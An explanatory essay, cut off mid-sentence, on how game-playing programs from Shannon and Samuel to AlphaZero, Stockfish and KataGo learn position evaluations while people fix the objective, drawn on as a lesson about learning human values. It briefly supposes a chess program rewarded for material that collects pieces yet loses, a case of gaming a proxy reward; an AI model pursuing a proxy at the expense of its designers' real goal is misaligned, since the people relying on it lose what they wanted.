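# Learned evaluation and fixed objectives in game-playing programs, and what they show about learning human values

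## How a game-playing program judges a position

Programs that play chess, Go and similar board games choose their moves by scoring positions. For decades programmers wrote the scoring rules by hand, with advice from strong players. Neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on examples, have since replaced these rules, and the programs that use them play better than any human. Some writers on artificial intelligence apply this lesson to the harder problem of human values. Nobody managed to write down what makes a chess position good, yet a network could learn it, so perhaps machines should also learn human values instead of having people try to write them down. Whether the lesson holds depends on exactly what the networks learned. Describing that precisely requires a few terms from game theory and from reinforcement learning, the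 branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error in response to numerical rewards.

### The game tree and the evaluation function

Each legal move in a chess position leads to a new position, in which the opponent has a number of replies, and so on. These positions form the *game tree*, with the current position at its root. The rules of chess do not let a game go on forever, so every branch ends in a finished game that the rules count as a win, a draw or a loss.

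A computer that could search the whole tree of possible games could play perfectly by working backwards from the finished games. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. Any other position is a draw. Claude Shannon described this procedure in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) and showed why it is impractical for chess. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives about a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. A machine that examined one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Computers are far faster now, but no plausible increase in speed would make the search feasible.

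In some games, a short calculation shows who will win with correct play. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, the calculation uses the binary digits of the pile sizes. Nobody knows such a formula for chess, and Shannon thought there probably never would be one, because the rules are too arbitrary and complicated.

A chess program therefore looks only some way down the tree. This is *search*, and it leaves the program with a large number of positions in which the game is still going on and the rules have assigned no result. The program needs some other way to score them, and the rule or network that does this is the *evaluation function*. Shannon offered a crude one as an illustration:

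f = 200 ΔK + 9 ΔQ + 5 ΔR + 3 (ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5 ΔW + 0.1 ΔM + …

In this shortened notation, Δ stands for White's count minus Black's, and K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. W counts doubled, backward or isolated pawns, and M is the number of legal moves available. The weights 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1 are the piece values that beginners still learn. Shannon cautioned that these principles are all generalisations from many games, have only "a kind of statistical validity", and fail in particular positions.

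Shannon gave the king a value of 200 so that checkmate would outweigh everything else in the sum, and remarked that any sufficiently large number would do. Experience of play might show that a queen is worth nine and a half pawns, but it has no bearing on the king's value, which is high because the rules end the game at checkmate. So even this first formula combined the aim of the game with rules of thumb about how to reach it.

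The program combines search with evaluation by assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies limit White to a score of +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first. This rule, called *minimax*, can be applied at any depth. It works badly if the search stops in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, a count of the pieces puts White a queen ahead, but that lead lasts only until Black's next move. Shannon therefore wanted the program to evaluate only quiet positions and to search further in the others.

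### Reward, return and value

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary for scoring, and it draws a line that the word "evaluation" blurs. A *reward* is a number that the program receives at each step. The rule that assigns it, the *reward function*, fixes what counts as success. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from the present step to the last. The *value* of a state *s* is the return that the program can expect from there, on average, under a given way of acting:

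V(s) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ | s]

Here r₁ is the next reward, rₙ is the reward at the final step, and E stands for an average over all the ways in which things may go from *s*, each weighted by its probability. (In tasks that never end, researchers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor to keep the sum finite. A board game ends, so it can do without one.)

Chess makes this very simple. Nothing that happens during the game counts in itself, so every reward is zero except the last. If *z* is the reward for the finished game, the sum collapses to

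V(s) = E[z | s],

which is the expected result. Under tournament scoring, with 1 point for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, this equals the probability of winning plus half the probability of drawing. Researchers often prefer +1, 0 and −1, and then V(s) is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. The second number is always twice the first minus one, so the two scales rank any set of moves in the same order.

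The expected result of a position depends on how the two sides play. If both played perfectly, every position would have one of only three values, win, draw or loss. Shannon imagined that two such players would look at the board for a moment before the first move, and then either one would resign or they would agree to a draw. Values in between arise because real players and programs make mistakes. A position with an extra queen and one with an extra pawn may both be theoretically won, but the first is much easier to win, so its expected result is higher.

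A program can learn such values from play. The usual classroom case is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). The programmer sets up a table with one entry for each position, meant to hold the probability of winning from there. Positions with three crosses in a row get 1, since the player with the crosses has already won. Lost positions get 0, and so do drawn ones if the programmer decides that a draw is as bad as a loss. All the others start at 0.5 as a guess. After each ordinary move, the program shifts the entry for the earlier position a small fraction α of the way towards the entry for the later one:

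V(earlier) ← V(earlier) + α [V(later) − V(earlier)]

With α at 0.1, a position that starts at 0.5 and leads straight to a win moves to 0.55. Over many games, the values of finished games spread back to the positions before them and eventually to the opening moves. The program learns the table entries for unfinished games, but the programmer fixed the entries for finished games beforehand, and play never changes them.

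### A worked example

Suppose a quiet move gives White a 40% chance of winning, a 50% chance of drawing and a 10% chance of losing. The expected result is 0.40 × 1 + 0.50 × ½ + 0.10 × 0 = 0.65 points, or 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 on the scale from −1 to 1. The figures come from *How AlphaZero Wins* (2017), a blog post by the chess player Dana Mackenzie, who found this way of scoring more logical than the older one because "we play chess to win games, not to win pawns".

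In this example, White's second option captures a rook but leaves White's king exposed. It wins 45% of the time, draws 10% and loses 45%.

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Material gained | Expected points | On the scale −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 40% | 50% | 10% | 0 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Rook capture | 45% | 10% | 45% | +5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

A program that stopped searching here and counted pieces would take the rook, while one that compared expected results would play the quiet move. The first program might avoid this mistake by searching deeper, but only if it searched far enough to find the attack on the king.

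Strong players know such positions well. Mackenzie works through a 2017 game in which AlphaZero, a program with a learned evaluation, gave up a piece for a single pawn, leaving it two points behind by the usual count. The opponent's remaining bishop was so shut in by its own pawns that Mackenzie thought it was worth no more than a pawn. His copy of Rybka, an older conventional program, searched eight moves ahead and rated the position as level, but AlphaZero went on to win.

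The same table shows something else. Suppose that White needs a win in the last round of a tournament, and that a draw is as useless as a loss. With the forecasts held fixed, the rook capture is now worth 0.45 and the quiet move 0.40, and White should take the rook. No estimate of what will happen has changed. What changed is the number attached to a draw, and a study of positions could not have supplied it, since it depends on what White is playing for. (In a real game White would also play the later moves differently, so the forecasts themselves would shift a little.)

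*Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (LCZero, 2020) explains why the pawn is an awkward unit for a chess program's evaluations. A lead that grows from one pawn to two usually turns a tenable game into a lost one for the other side, while a lead that grows from ten to eleven changes nothing. Leela Chess Zero, LCZero's open-source program, had always worked with probabilities internally, and until July 2019 it treated a draw as half a win, so its output was an expected score. Networks since then give the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, which distinguishes between positions with the same expected score. LCZero compares two drawn games from one computer match, both consistent with an expected score near one half. In the first, the program put the chance of a draw below one half up to move 50, with real winning chances for both players. In the second, it forecast a near-certain draw from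 early on. Even programs that still display evaluations in pawns have largely given up the old meaning, and in Stockfish a lead of 1.0 now stands for a 50% chance of winning, whatever the pieces on the board.

### Ends and means

A chess player carefully protects the queen but gives it up at once if that forces checkmate. Benjamin Van Roy's *Reward Learning* (2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, uses this example to distinguish two kinds of goal. Philosophers and AI researchers call winning the player's *terminal* objective because the player values it for its own sake, and say the queen has *instrumental* value because it matters only insofar as it helps the player win. Chess is unusual in that anyone can write down its terminal objective completely. Leaving draws aside, Van Roy assigns 1 to every winning position, −1 to every losing position and 0 to all others.

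Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) makes the distinction more exact. In his example, a man wants to give penicillin to his sister, who has pneumonia. She has a 90% chance of living with the drug and a 30% chance without it. Her survival has utility 1 and her death utility 0, so giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Yudkowsky treats utility, which belongs to outcomes, and expected utility, which belongs to actions, as different types of thing, even though both are numbers. Instrumental value depends on beliefs about what leads to what, so if the brother came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would stop valuing the drug but still want his sister to live as much as before. Similarly, a chess player who spots a winning queen sacrifice stops valuing the queen at nine pawns but still wants to win as much as before.

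Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, connect this to the mathematics above. They use the reward function to express a person's terminal goals. Instrumental goals appear in the value function, where a state can score highly because of what it leads to, even if it has no reward of its own. In their example, an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She would make the same choice whether she likes vegetables better or dislikes them and eats them for her health, but in the second case a healthier ice cream would suit her well.

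In the standard textbook account of reinforcement learning, rewards are primary and values are secondary, because values are predictions of rewards and the only purpose of estimating them is to obtain more reward. In practice, though, a program chooses its moves by value, and values are much harder to determine than rewards, so most of the work in the field goes into estimating values. This helps to explain why success in estimating values can look like a solution to the whole problem.

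The same account warns that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, and never for taking pieces or controlling the centre, since otherwise it might find a way to collect the pieces and lose the game. Material can safely appear in an evaluation function as a guess about the result, because a programmer can correct the guess when it proves wrong. If material were the reward, there would be no separate goal to correct it against, and the rook capture in the table would be the right move. A program's working target can still be a means to an end from its maker's point of view. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, describes a simple program that maximises the worth of its pieces three turns ahead, and treats winning as the terminal value implicit in the design.

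In reinforcement learning, a "value" is a forecast, whereas "human values" usually means what people care about for its own sake, which is closer to what the field calls reward. So "the network learned values" can be true in the first sense and false in the second. Did the famous game-playing programs learn the objective itself, or only an estimate of how well a position serves an objective that somebody had given them? If they learned only the estimate, what does their success imply about learning human values?

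## What neural networks learned in chess, and what was given to them

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes one of the first programs that improved its own evaluation function. Checkers is simpler than chess, and the program was tiny by later standards, but Samuel still had to decide which parts of the evaluation the program could change. Everyone who has built such a program since has faced the same decision. The programs differ in how much they learned, what people fixed beforehand, and where the correct answers for training came from.

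### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's program scored a position much as Shannon's formula did, by adding up weighted terms. Samuel supplied 38 terms that he thought might be relevant to good play, and the program used 16 at a time. It worked out the weights itself, including whether a term should count for or against a player, and replaced terms that repeatedly proved unhelpful with unused ones.

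Samuel fixed two parts of his checkers program so that learning could not change them. One was a separate test for the end of the game, which comes when one side cannot move. The other was the *piece advantage*, a term that compares the two sides' pieces and counts a king as worth one and a half ordinary men. This term had a permanent place in the sum the program used to score positions.

The program learned by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game, while Alpha adjusted its weights after each move. Alpha looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached and worked back by minimax to a score for the current position. It compared this score with the one it had given its previous position. If the new score was higher, the old one had presumably been too low, and Alpha gave more weight to the terms that had counted in its favour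 and less to those that had counted against it. If the new score was lower, it did the reverse. The adjustment was twice as large when the piece advantage had changed, and four times as large when the difference indicated an almost certain win or loss.

The method worked, though erratically. In the first series of 28 games, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, and two of them later regained it with their signs reversed. By the end, the program played at what Samuel called a better-than-average level, and some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable". It still had not learned how to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

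Samuel explained that he had fixed the piece advantage because reversing its sign would make the program play give-away checkers, in which the player tries to lose his own pieces. Further learning would only make it better at that. A programmer who did not know the correct sign could find it by testing, but the experimenter still had to fix it, because "in effect, it is one of the instructions to the machine defining its task".

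The aim of checkers is to leave the opponent without a move, not to have more pieces. Samuel knew this, and chose the piece count as the fixed term because it is related to that aim and the program could measure it long before the end of the game. The fixed term was therefore a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted, and during training it largely played the role that a reward plays in later programs.

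### Why an evaluation needs an anchor

There was also a technical reason for fixing something. Alpha learned by making its earlier scores agree with its later ones, and a program can achieve perfect agreement without learning anything about the game. In a footnote, Samuel gave the example of an evaluation that counts the squares on the board. Every position gets the same score, so successive scores never differ and there is nothing to correct. The scores also give the program no basis for choosing between moves.

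The same thing can happen with the update rule for noughts and crosses in the previous section. If every entry in the table equals some constant *c*, each update adds α(*c* − *c*), which is zero, so the table never changes. Only the fixed entries for finished games prevent this, because they include both 1 and 0 and so cannot all equal *c*. An *anchor* here is a score that does not come from the program's own later estimates.

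Forcing the evaluation to include the piece advantage makes useless evaluations less likely, because the piece count changes with every capture. Samuel thought this ruled them out, but if some of the adjustable terms rise and fall with the piece count, the program can weight them to cancel the fixed term, which makes the total nearly constant again.

When Alpha had failed against Beta a set number of times, usually three, Samuel's program made a drastic change by setting Alpha's leading weight to zero. Samuel thought Alpha had got stuck on a minor peak, a set of weights that no small change would improve. Alpha may instead have drifted towards scores that agreed with one another but had little to do with winning.

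As a second check, Beta adopted Alpha's weights only if Alpha won their game or was ahead when the program stopped it. After the first series, Samuel required Alpha to win a majority of games, so that one lucky game could not pass bad weights to Beta. Game results therefore had some influence on which weights were kept, although the program never used them as the correct value for an individual position.

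### NeuroChess and the final result

Later programs learned directly from the results of games. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon adjusted a neural network so that its forecasts of the result matched later forecasts and, at the end of the game, the actual result. *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation* (Gomboc, Marsland and Buro, 2004) reports that TD-Gammon reached strong amateur level after 300,000 games against itself. Later versions with specialised backgammon knowledge and search became world-class.

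Chess proved much harder. Thrun, in *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* (1995), described NeuroChess, whose evaluation was a neural network trained on the final results of games. From White's point of view, the correct answer for a final position was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For earlier positions, it was the network's own estimate two half-moves later (one move by each side), multiplied by a discount factor γ of 0.98:

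V_target(s_t) = γ · V(s_{t+2})

An anchor has to carry enough weight in training to affect what a network learns. The programmer had supplied a proper anchor, the result of each game, but the network could almost ignore it. For every position before the end, the equation only required the value to equal 0.98 times the value of a later position, and a network that gives 0 to every position satisfies this exactly. Such a network is wrong only at the end of a game, and only if the game was not drawn. If a game supplies 40 training positions, it gets at least 39 of them right, despite being useless. Thrun therefore multiplied the learning rate for final positions by 20, a figure he found by experiment.

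Thrun also chose the discount factor, which slightly changed what the network was estimating. V would ideally be the expected result without the discount, but with it a certain win 40 moves away is worth only 0.98^40, or about 0.45, so the program favours faster wins. Thrun found that learning failed completely without the discount. Samuel had run into a similar problem in another version of his program, which memorised positions with their scores. With two kings against one, every move led to a position marked as winning, so the scores did not favour moves that made progress. He fixed this by reducing a score slightly for each move of delay, and called the result a "sense of direction".

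NeuroChess also depended heavily on human knowledge. The network received 175 hand-designed features of the position instead of the bare board. A second network, trained on 120,000 expert games, predicted how those features would change over the next two half-moves and helped the first learn which ones mattered. Many of the training positions also came from grandmaster games, where a central queen is correlated with winning because grandmasters bring the queen to the centre when it is safe there. The network wrongly learned that a central queen is good in itself, so NeuroChess brought its queen out in the first three moves. More self-play removed the error, but self-play needed search and greatly lengthened the training.

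NeuroChess won about 13% of its games against GNU-Chess, which used a conventional evaluation. Both used the same search to the same depth, so the test compared the evaluations fairly directly, and the learned one was clearly worse. When GNU-Chess searched four half-moves deep and NeuroChess two, NeuroChess won 11 games out of 2,400. The learned evaluation was also slow, since a large network took about a hundred times as long to compute as a good linear formula.

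### How AlphaZero learned

More than twenty years later, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaZero, which needed neither the hand-designed features nor the expert games. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same method, using a separate network for each game (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

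The network takes a position *s* and outputs a list **p** of probabilities for the possible moves and a number *v* that estimates the expected result from that position. Its weights are random at the start of training, so both outputs are useless at that point.

To choose a move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*. It follows many lines of play, called simulations, from the current position. At each step it favours moves that it has rarely tried, that have a high probability in **p** and that have led to high values of *v*. When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program includes the estimate in the averages for the moves that led there. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) retrained the program to study it and used 800 simulations per move. The search produces a new set of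 move probabilities, **π**, based on how often it tried each move. These are usually better than the network's first guess because the search looks further ahead.

The program plays both sides in this way until the game is over. The rules of chess then determine the *outcome label z*, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position that the program takes from the game for training receives this label, from the point of view of the player to move. A computer then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

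l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result and the estimate. The second falls as **p** gets closer to the probabilities found by the search. The third discourages very large weights. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

The squared error is what makes *v* a forecast. Take the quiet move from the table in the previous section, which gave a 40% chance of winning, 50% of drawing and 10% of losing. No single game has a result of 0.30, and the label is always +1, 0 or −1. If the network gives the estimate *v* to this position over many games, its average error is

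0.4(1 − v)² + 0.5(0 − v)² + 0.1(−1 − v)² = 0.5 − 0.6v + v²

The average squared error is smallest when *v* is 0.30, the expected value of the result. Even then the error is 0.41, because the outcome is uncertain. In practice the program rarely meets the same middlegame position many times, so the network has to carry over what it has learned from similar ones.

Training adjusts **p** to match the results of the program's own search, which depends on *v*. Only *v* is compared directly with something outside the program's own estimates, the result of the game, *z*. If *z* were meaningless, the search would provide nothing useful for training **p**. Training changed millions of weights but not the scores for a win, a draw and a loss, which the programmers had set.

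Not every training label came from a finished game. In the training run that McGrath and colleagues studied, the program had to play only 20% of its games to the end. In the other 80%, it could resign when its network estimated an expected score of 5% or less (−0.9 on the scale from −1 to 1), so the network's own estimate determined the label of a resigned game. Resigning saves a great deal of time and probably does little harm, because the games played to the end would correct a network that wrongly rated some type of position as lost. Without those games, the error could keep reinforcing itself.

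Besides the scoring, people gave AlphaZero the rules of chess, including which moves were legal and when a game was over. They also chose the form of the network, the search procedure, the amount of random variation in self-play and the way to represent the board, including counters for repeated positions and for the fifty-move rule. They did not program it with the knowledge that a queen is worth more than a rook or that an exposed king is in danger.

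### The match with Stockfish

The 2017 preprint reported a 100-game match against Stockfish, then the reigning computer champion, in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. DeepMind's *AlphaZero* (2018), a blog post that accompanied the full paper in *Science*, reported a later match of 1,000 games, in which AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. The other 839 were draws, so AlphaZero scored 574.5 points, or about 57%.

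AlphaZero's opponent was the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, which used a hand-written evaluation. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the championship. AlphaZero used 44 cores and four of Google's first-generation TPUs, chips designed for neural networks. The time limit was three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move. DeepMind also played matches from common human openings and from the championship's starting positions, and tested AlphaZero against a newer development version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero won every match.

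The match compared two complete systems, and DeepMind ran each on the type of hardware it was designed for. AlphaZero differed from Stockfish in both search and evaluation, so the result does not show how much each contributed. But AlphaZero won while examining about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, which suggests that its network evaluated positions very well. Thrun's network was also slow, but its evaluations were not good enough to make up for that.

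### What AlphaZero learned about chess

AlphaZero's evaluation is spread over millions of weights, so nobody can read it directly as they can Shannon's formula. McGrath and colleagues looked for familiar chess concepts in it indirectly. They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of many concepts in each position, including the components of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation and 116 others, such as forks and pins. They then tried to predict each concept from the network's internal activity with a simple linear formula. If the formula predicts a concept better from that activity than from the raw board, the network has probably computed something related to the concept.

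It worked better for many of the concepts. The researchers repeated the analysis at different points in training and found that many concepts appeared at about the same early stage, when the program's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run gave similar results. The researchers also tried to predict *v* from the human concepts. Material was the most important predictor early in training, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

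The results of McGrath and colleagues are evidence that AlphaZero, which learned without human games, discovered many of the things human players consider important. They are weaker evidence about how the program chooses its moves. As McGrath and colleagues point out, their method detects a correlation between a concept and the network's activity, and does not prove that the concept causes anything. The method's predictions were also incomplete, so some of what the network computes does not match the human concepts.

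The simplest example is the value of the pieces. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) estimates it from the results of games AlphaZero played against itself at one second per move. With a pawn as 1, the estimates are 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. Shannon's figures were 3, 3, 5 and 9. Nobody gave AlphaZero piece values, and the estimates can change if the rules of the game change. The estimates are averages over many positions, so they are compatible with DeepMind's remark that AlphaZero seems to value material less than other programs do.

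The king does not appear among these estimates. AlphaZero needs no equivalent of Shannon's 200 points, because the label records who won.

### Stockfish's networks and labels at second hand

Stockfish's developers soon added a neural network of their own, in Stockfish 12, released in September 2020. It was a small network of a type called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), which came from computer shogi. A single move changes the position of only one or two pieces, so the program can reuse most of the first layer's calculation. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor and for Stockfish's existing search, which looks at millions of positions. Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation for some positions until version 16.1, released in February 2024. In 2026 the engine still combines a search designed by people with evaluation by neural networks.

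Unlike AlphaZero, these networks learn in large part from positions that an engine has already scored. Developers can mix this score with the result of the game in any proportion. The earliest networks learned from scores that Stockfish produced by searching with its hand-written evaluation, while later ones have relied heavily on data from Leela Chess Zero. An engine's score is a more precise label than a game's result because it can distinguish a slight advantage from a large one in a single example, but it is still an estimate, and the new network may copy its mistakes.

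In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind took this further with ChessBench, a collection of ten million human games with positions and possible moves scored by Stockfish 16. They trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict those scores. The best of these networks played very strong chess without searching ahead. Although the positions came from human games, the transformers learned from Stockfish's scores, not from who had won or which moves the players had chosen.

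Such labels can be traced back to the results of games. The transformers learned from Stockfish 16, whose networks had learned partly from Leela Chess Zero. Leela had learned from the results of games against itself, which were decided by the rules of chess. The connection through Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation is less direct, because that evaluation began with what programmers and strong players believed about chess. But it had been tested against results as well. Gomboc and colleagues describe the usual practice, in which programmers adjust an engine's weights by hand and then have it play many games against other programs to see whether the change helped.

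Human opinion can also be the label itself. Gomboc and colleagues used 649,698 positions from *Chess Informant*, a series of volumes in which experts annotate important games. The annotators mark positions with one of seven symbols, which range from "White is winning" through "equal" to "Black is winning". The researchers used these marks to tune weights in the open-source program Crafty. They took pairs of positions and checked whether Crafty and the annotators agreed about which was better for White. If S⁺ is the number of agreements, S⁻ the number of disagreements and *n* the number of positions, their measure is

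τ = (S⁺ − S⁻) / [n(n − 1)/2]

which is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Crafty's τ was 0.21 when it searched one half-move ahead, and it rose steadily to 0.58 at seven. Deeper search was already known to improve play, so the rise suggested that agreement with the experts was a reasonable sign of a good evaluation. The argument is needed because imitating people and playing well can come apart. The team behind Deep Thought, the forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue, had tuned their program to choose the same moves as grandmasters and found that this was "not really the same thing" as making it stronger.

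| Program | What it learned | What people fixed | Correct answers in training | Where these came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's checkers program | Choice and weights of 16 terms | The list of terms, the piece-advantage term | Its own later scores, with the piece count as anchor | Samuel's choice of proxy, with game results as a check |
| NeuroChess | Weights of a network | Features, discount factor, scores for results | Its own later estimates and the final result | The rules of chess |
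| AlphaZero | A network for values and moves | Rules, scores for results, search, form of the network | Game results for *v*, its own search for **p** | The rules of chess |
| Stockfish since 2020 | Weights of a small network | Search, form of the network, mix of labels | Scores from engines, and game results | Mostly the rules, partly human judgment |
| ChessBench transformers | Weights of a large network | Choice of games, form of the network | Scores from Stockfish 16 | As for Stockfish |
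| Crafty, as tuned by Gomboc and colleagues | Selected weights | The terms, the search | Annotators' symbols | Human judgment |

Crafty's labels are the only ones in the table that came directly from people's opinions of positions, and those opinions are about who stands better. An annotator who writes that White is winning assumes that White wants to win and is forecasting how the game should go. A deeper search or the rest of the game may show that the forecast was wrong. Learning from a million such labels could help a program judge better which positions are promising, but the annotators already had the aim of the game from the rules before they marked any positions.

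## How to tell a learned estimate from a learned objective

Most of the programs so far are easy to classify, because we can point to the rule of the game or the line of code that decides who won. Some others are harder to classify. MuZero learns to predict its own rewards, a team of agents for the video game Quake III developed rewards that no programmer wrote, and the chess program Deep Pink learned to evaluate positions from games without being given their results. Two questions help classify such programs.

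The *retraining question* is whether the learned quantity would change to match if people changed the definition of winning and retrained the program from scratch, keeping everything else the same. The *error question* is whether anything outside the learned quantity can show that it is wrong. If both answers are yes, the quantity is an estimate, because something else determines what it should be. If both are no, the program has learned an objective, because the quantity itself determines what counts as success.

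In chess, for example, stalemate occurs when the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, and the ordinary rules make it a draw. Suppose White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7, Black has a king on e8, and it is White's move. White can keep the pawn only by moving the king to e6, which stalemates Black. AlphaZero's training label for a game that ends this way is 0, so its network should learn to give the position a value near 0. If the rules made stalemate a win for the player who forces it, the label would be +1 and the value should rise towards 1.

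The network's value can also be wrong. Suppose it gives 0.9 to a certain type of position, and the program then averages only 0.2 from such positions over several hundred games. One loss would prove little, since a forecast of 0.9 leaves room for some losses, but an average of 0.2 shows that the forecast was too high. Game results cannot show that a win should have counted for less than the +1 the programmers gave it, because they only measure how often the program wins.

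The two questions can also have different answers. If Samuel had switched to give-away checkers and left his fixed piece-advantage term alone, retraining would not have changed the term, so the answer to the retraining question is no. But a player with more pieces can still lose, so game results can show that the piece count is a poor guide in some positions, and the answer to that question is yes. One would expect this combination from a proxy that people set by hand.

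### AlphaZero under different rules

Nenad Tomašev, Ulrich Paquet and colleagues came close to testing the retraining question in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. To find out which rule changes would make chess more interesting, they trained AlphaZero from scratch under the ordinary rules and under nine altered sets of rules, with the same training settings each time. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, assessed the games.

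Eight of the nine changes affect which moves are legal. For example, one bans castling, another ("torpedo") lets pawns advance two squares from anywhere on the board, and another lets them move sideways. Only "stalemate=win" changes the definition of winning. Players of shatranj, an ancestor of chess, also counted stalemate as a win.

After retraining with stalemate as a win, AlphaZero won 37.2% of its decisive games by stalemate. The researchers point out that this figure exaggerates the rule's importance, because the program often stalemated its opponent when it could have given checkmate. That habit is the study's most useful result for the retraining question. Under ordinary rules it would have turned wins into draws, but both endings were now labeled +1, and the program treated them as interchangeable.

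The rule had a smaller effect on the rest of the game. Each version of AlphaZero played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. At both speeds, stalemate=win was among the four variants with the fewest draws, along with torpedo, a milder form of torpedo and no castling. But draws became more common with longer thinking time under every set of rules. Kramnik judged the rule's overall effect minor and thought a careful defender could almost always draw without needing stalemate.

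The openings support his view. The researchers measured how much extra information it takes to describe one network's likely opening moves using another network's probabilities. Over the first 20 half-moves, ordinary chess differed from stalemate=win by 2.59 units and from sideways pawns by 24.23.

The piece values given earlier for ordinary chess come from this study, which estimated piece values for every set of rules. The researchers fitted a formula that predicts the result of a game from the difference between the two players' counts of each piece, then divided each piece's weight by the pawn's.

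| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | White's score at 1 second | White's score at 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| Stalemate=win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| Torpedo | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 | 56.8% | 54.0% |
| Sideways pawns | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 | 52.8% | 50.5% |

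When pawns can move sideways, they become so much stronger that a knight is worth less than two of them, and AlphaZero often exchanged a knight or bishop for two pawns.

The fall in the rook's value from 5.63 to 4.76 under stalemate=win is harder to interpret. An extra pawn may be worth more when the defender can't escape through stalemate, which would lower the value of every other piece as measured in pawns. But the rook's value also fell, to 5.02, when the researchers banned castling, which doesn't change the definition of winning. They warn against treating the estimates as a gold standard and describe the values for stalemate=win as similar to the ordinary ones. The piece values are good evidence that AlphaZero's evaluation depends on the rules as a whole, but the games won by stalemate are better evidence that it depends on the definition of winning.

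### Winning by more, and winning sooner

AlphaZero's training label records only who won, so a Go program trained the same way gets no more reward for winning by 20 points than by half a point. Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, note that such programs often make obviously poor moves once victory is assured and occasionally lose their lead as a result. One remedy is to change the reward.

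Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, did this for KataGo, an open-source Go program. If *x* is the final margin in points, KataGo chooses moves to maximise the expected value of

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first part is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second increases with the margin but flattens out, so that the program does not pursue very large but unlikely wins. Here *b* is the width of the board, and *x*₀ is the centre of the curve, which the program resets before each search to the margin that its network predicts. The weight *c* determines how much the margin matters. Wu set it at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after the first two days of a 19-day training run.

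On a full-sized board, *b* is 19. With *c* at 0.5 and *x*₀ at 0, a win by half a point is worth about 1.01, a win by 38 points about 1.35, and a loss by half a point about −1.01. Suppose the program must choose between a certain win by half a point and a gamble with a 90% chance of winning by 38 points and a 10% chance of losing by half a point. The gamble is worth about 0.9 × 1.35 − 0.1 × 1.01, or 1.1, so the program takes it. If only wins and losses counted, the gamble would be worth 0.8 and the certain win 1, so the program would choose the certain win.

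KataGo's network learns to predict both the winner and the final margin. These predictions are estimates because they can be checked against the count at the end of the game, and they would change under different scoring rules. The network does not learn *c*, the weight on the margin. Wu chose to reward the margin because it makes KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap. If winning were all that mattered, he could have compared different weights by the number of games they won. KataGo's test for new networks did count only wins, and a new network had to win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one to replace it. But test games could not determine how many wins to give up for a more useful analysis tool.

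Schmidt and colleagues call KataGo's curve "ad hoc" and try to avoid setting a weight by hand. Their method requires only a ranking of outcomes, such as quick wins first, then slow wins, then draws, and quick losses last. After each game, the player's reward is the fraction of recent training games that ended in a worse outcome for that side. As the program improves, the same outcome can earn a different reward.

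Because the rewards keep changing, the network does not predict them. It predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss and the number of moves remaining, and the program converts these into a value using the current rewards. If the forecast is a 60% chance of winning in 11 half-moves, a 35% chance of losing in 14 and a 5% chance of a draw, the value is

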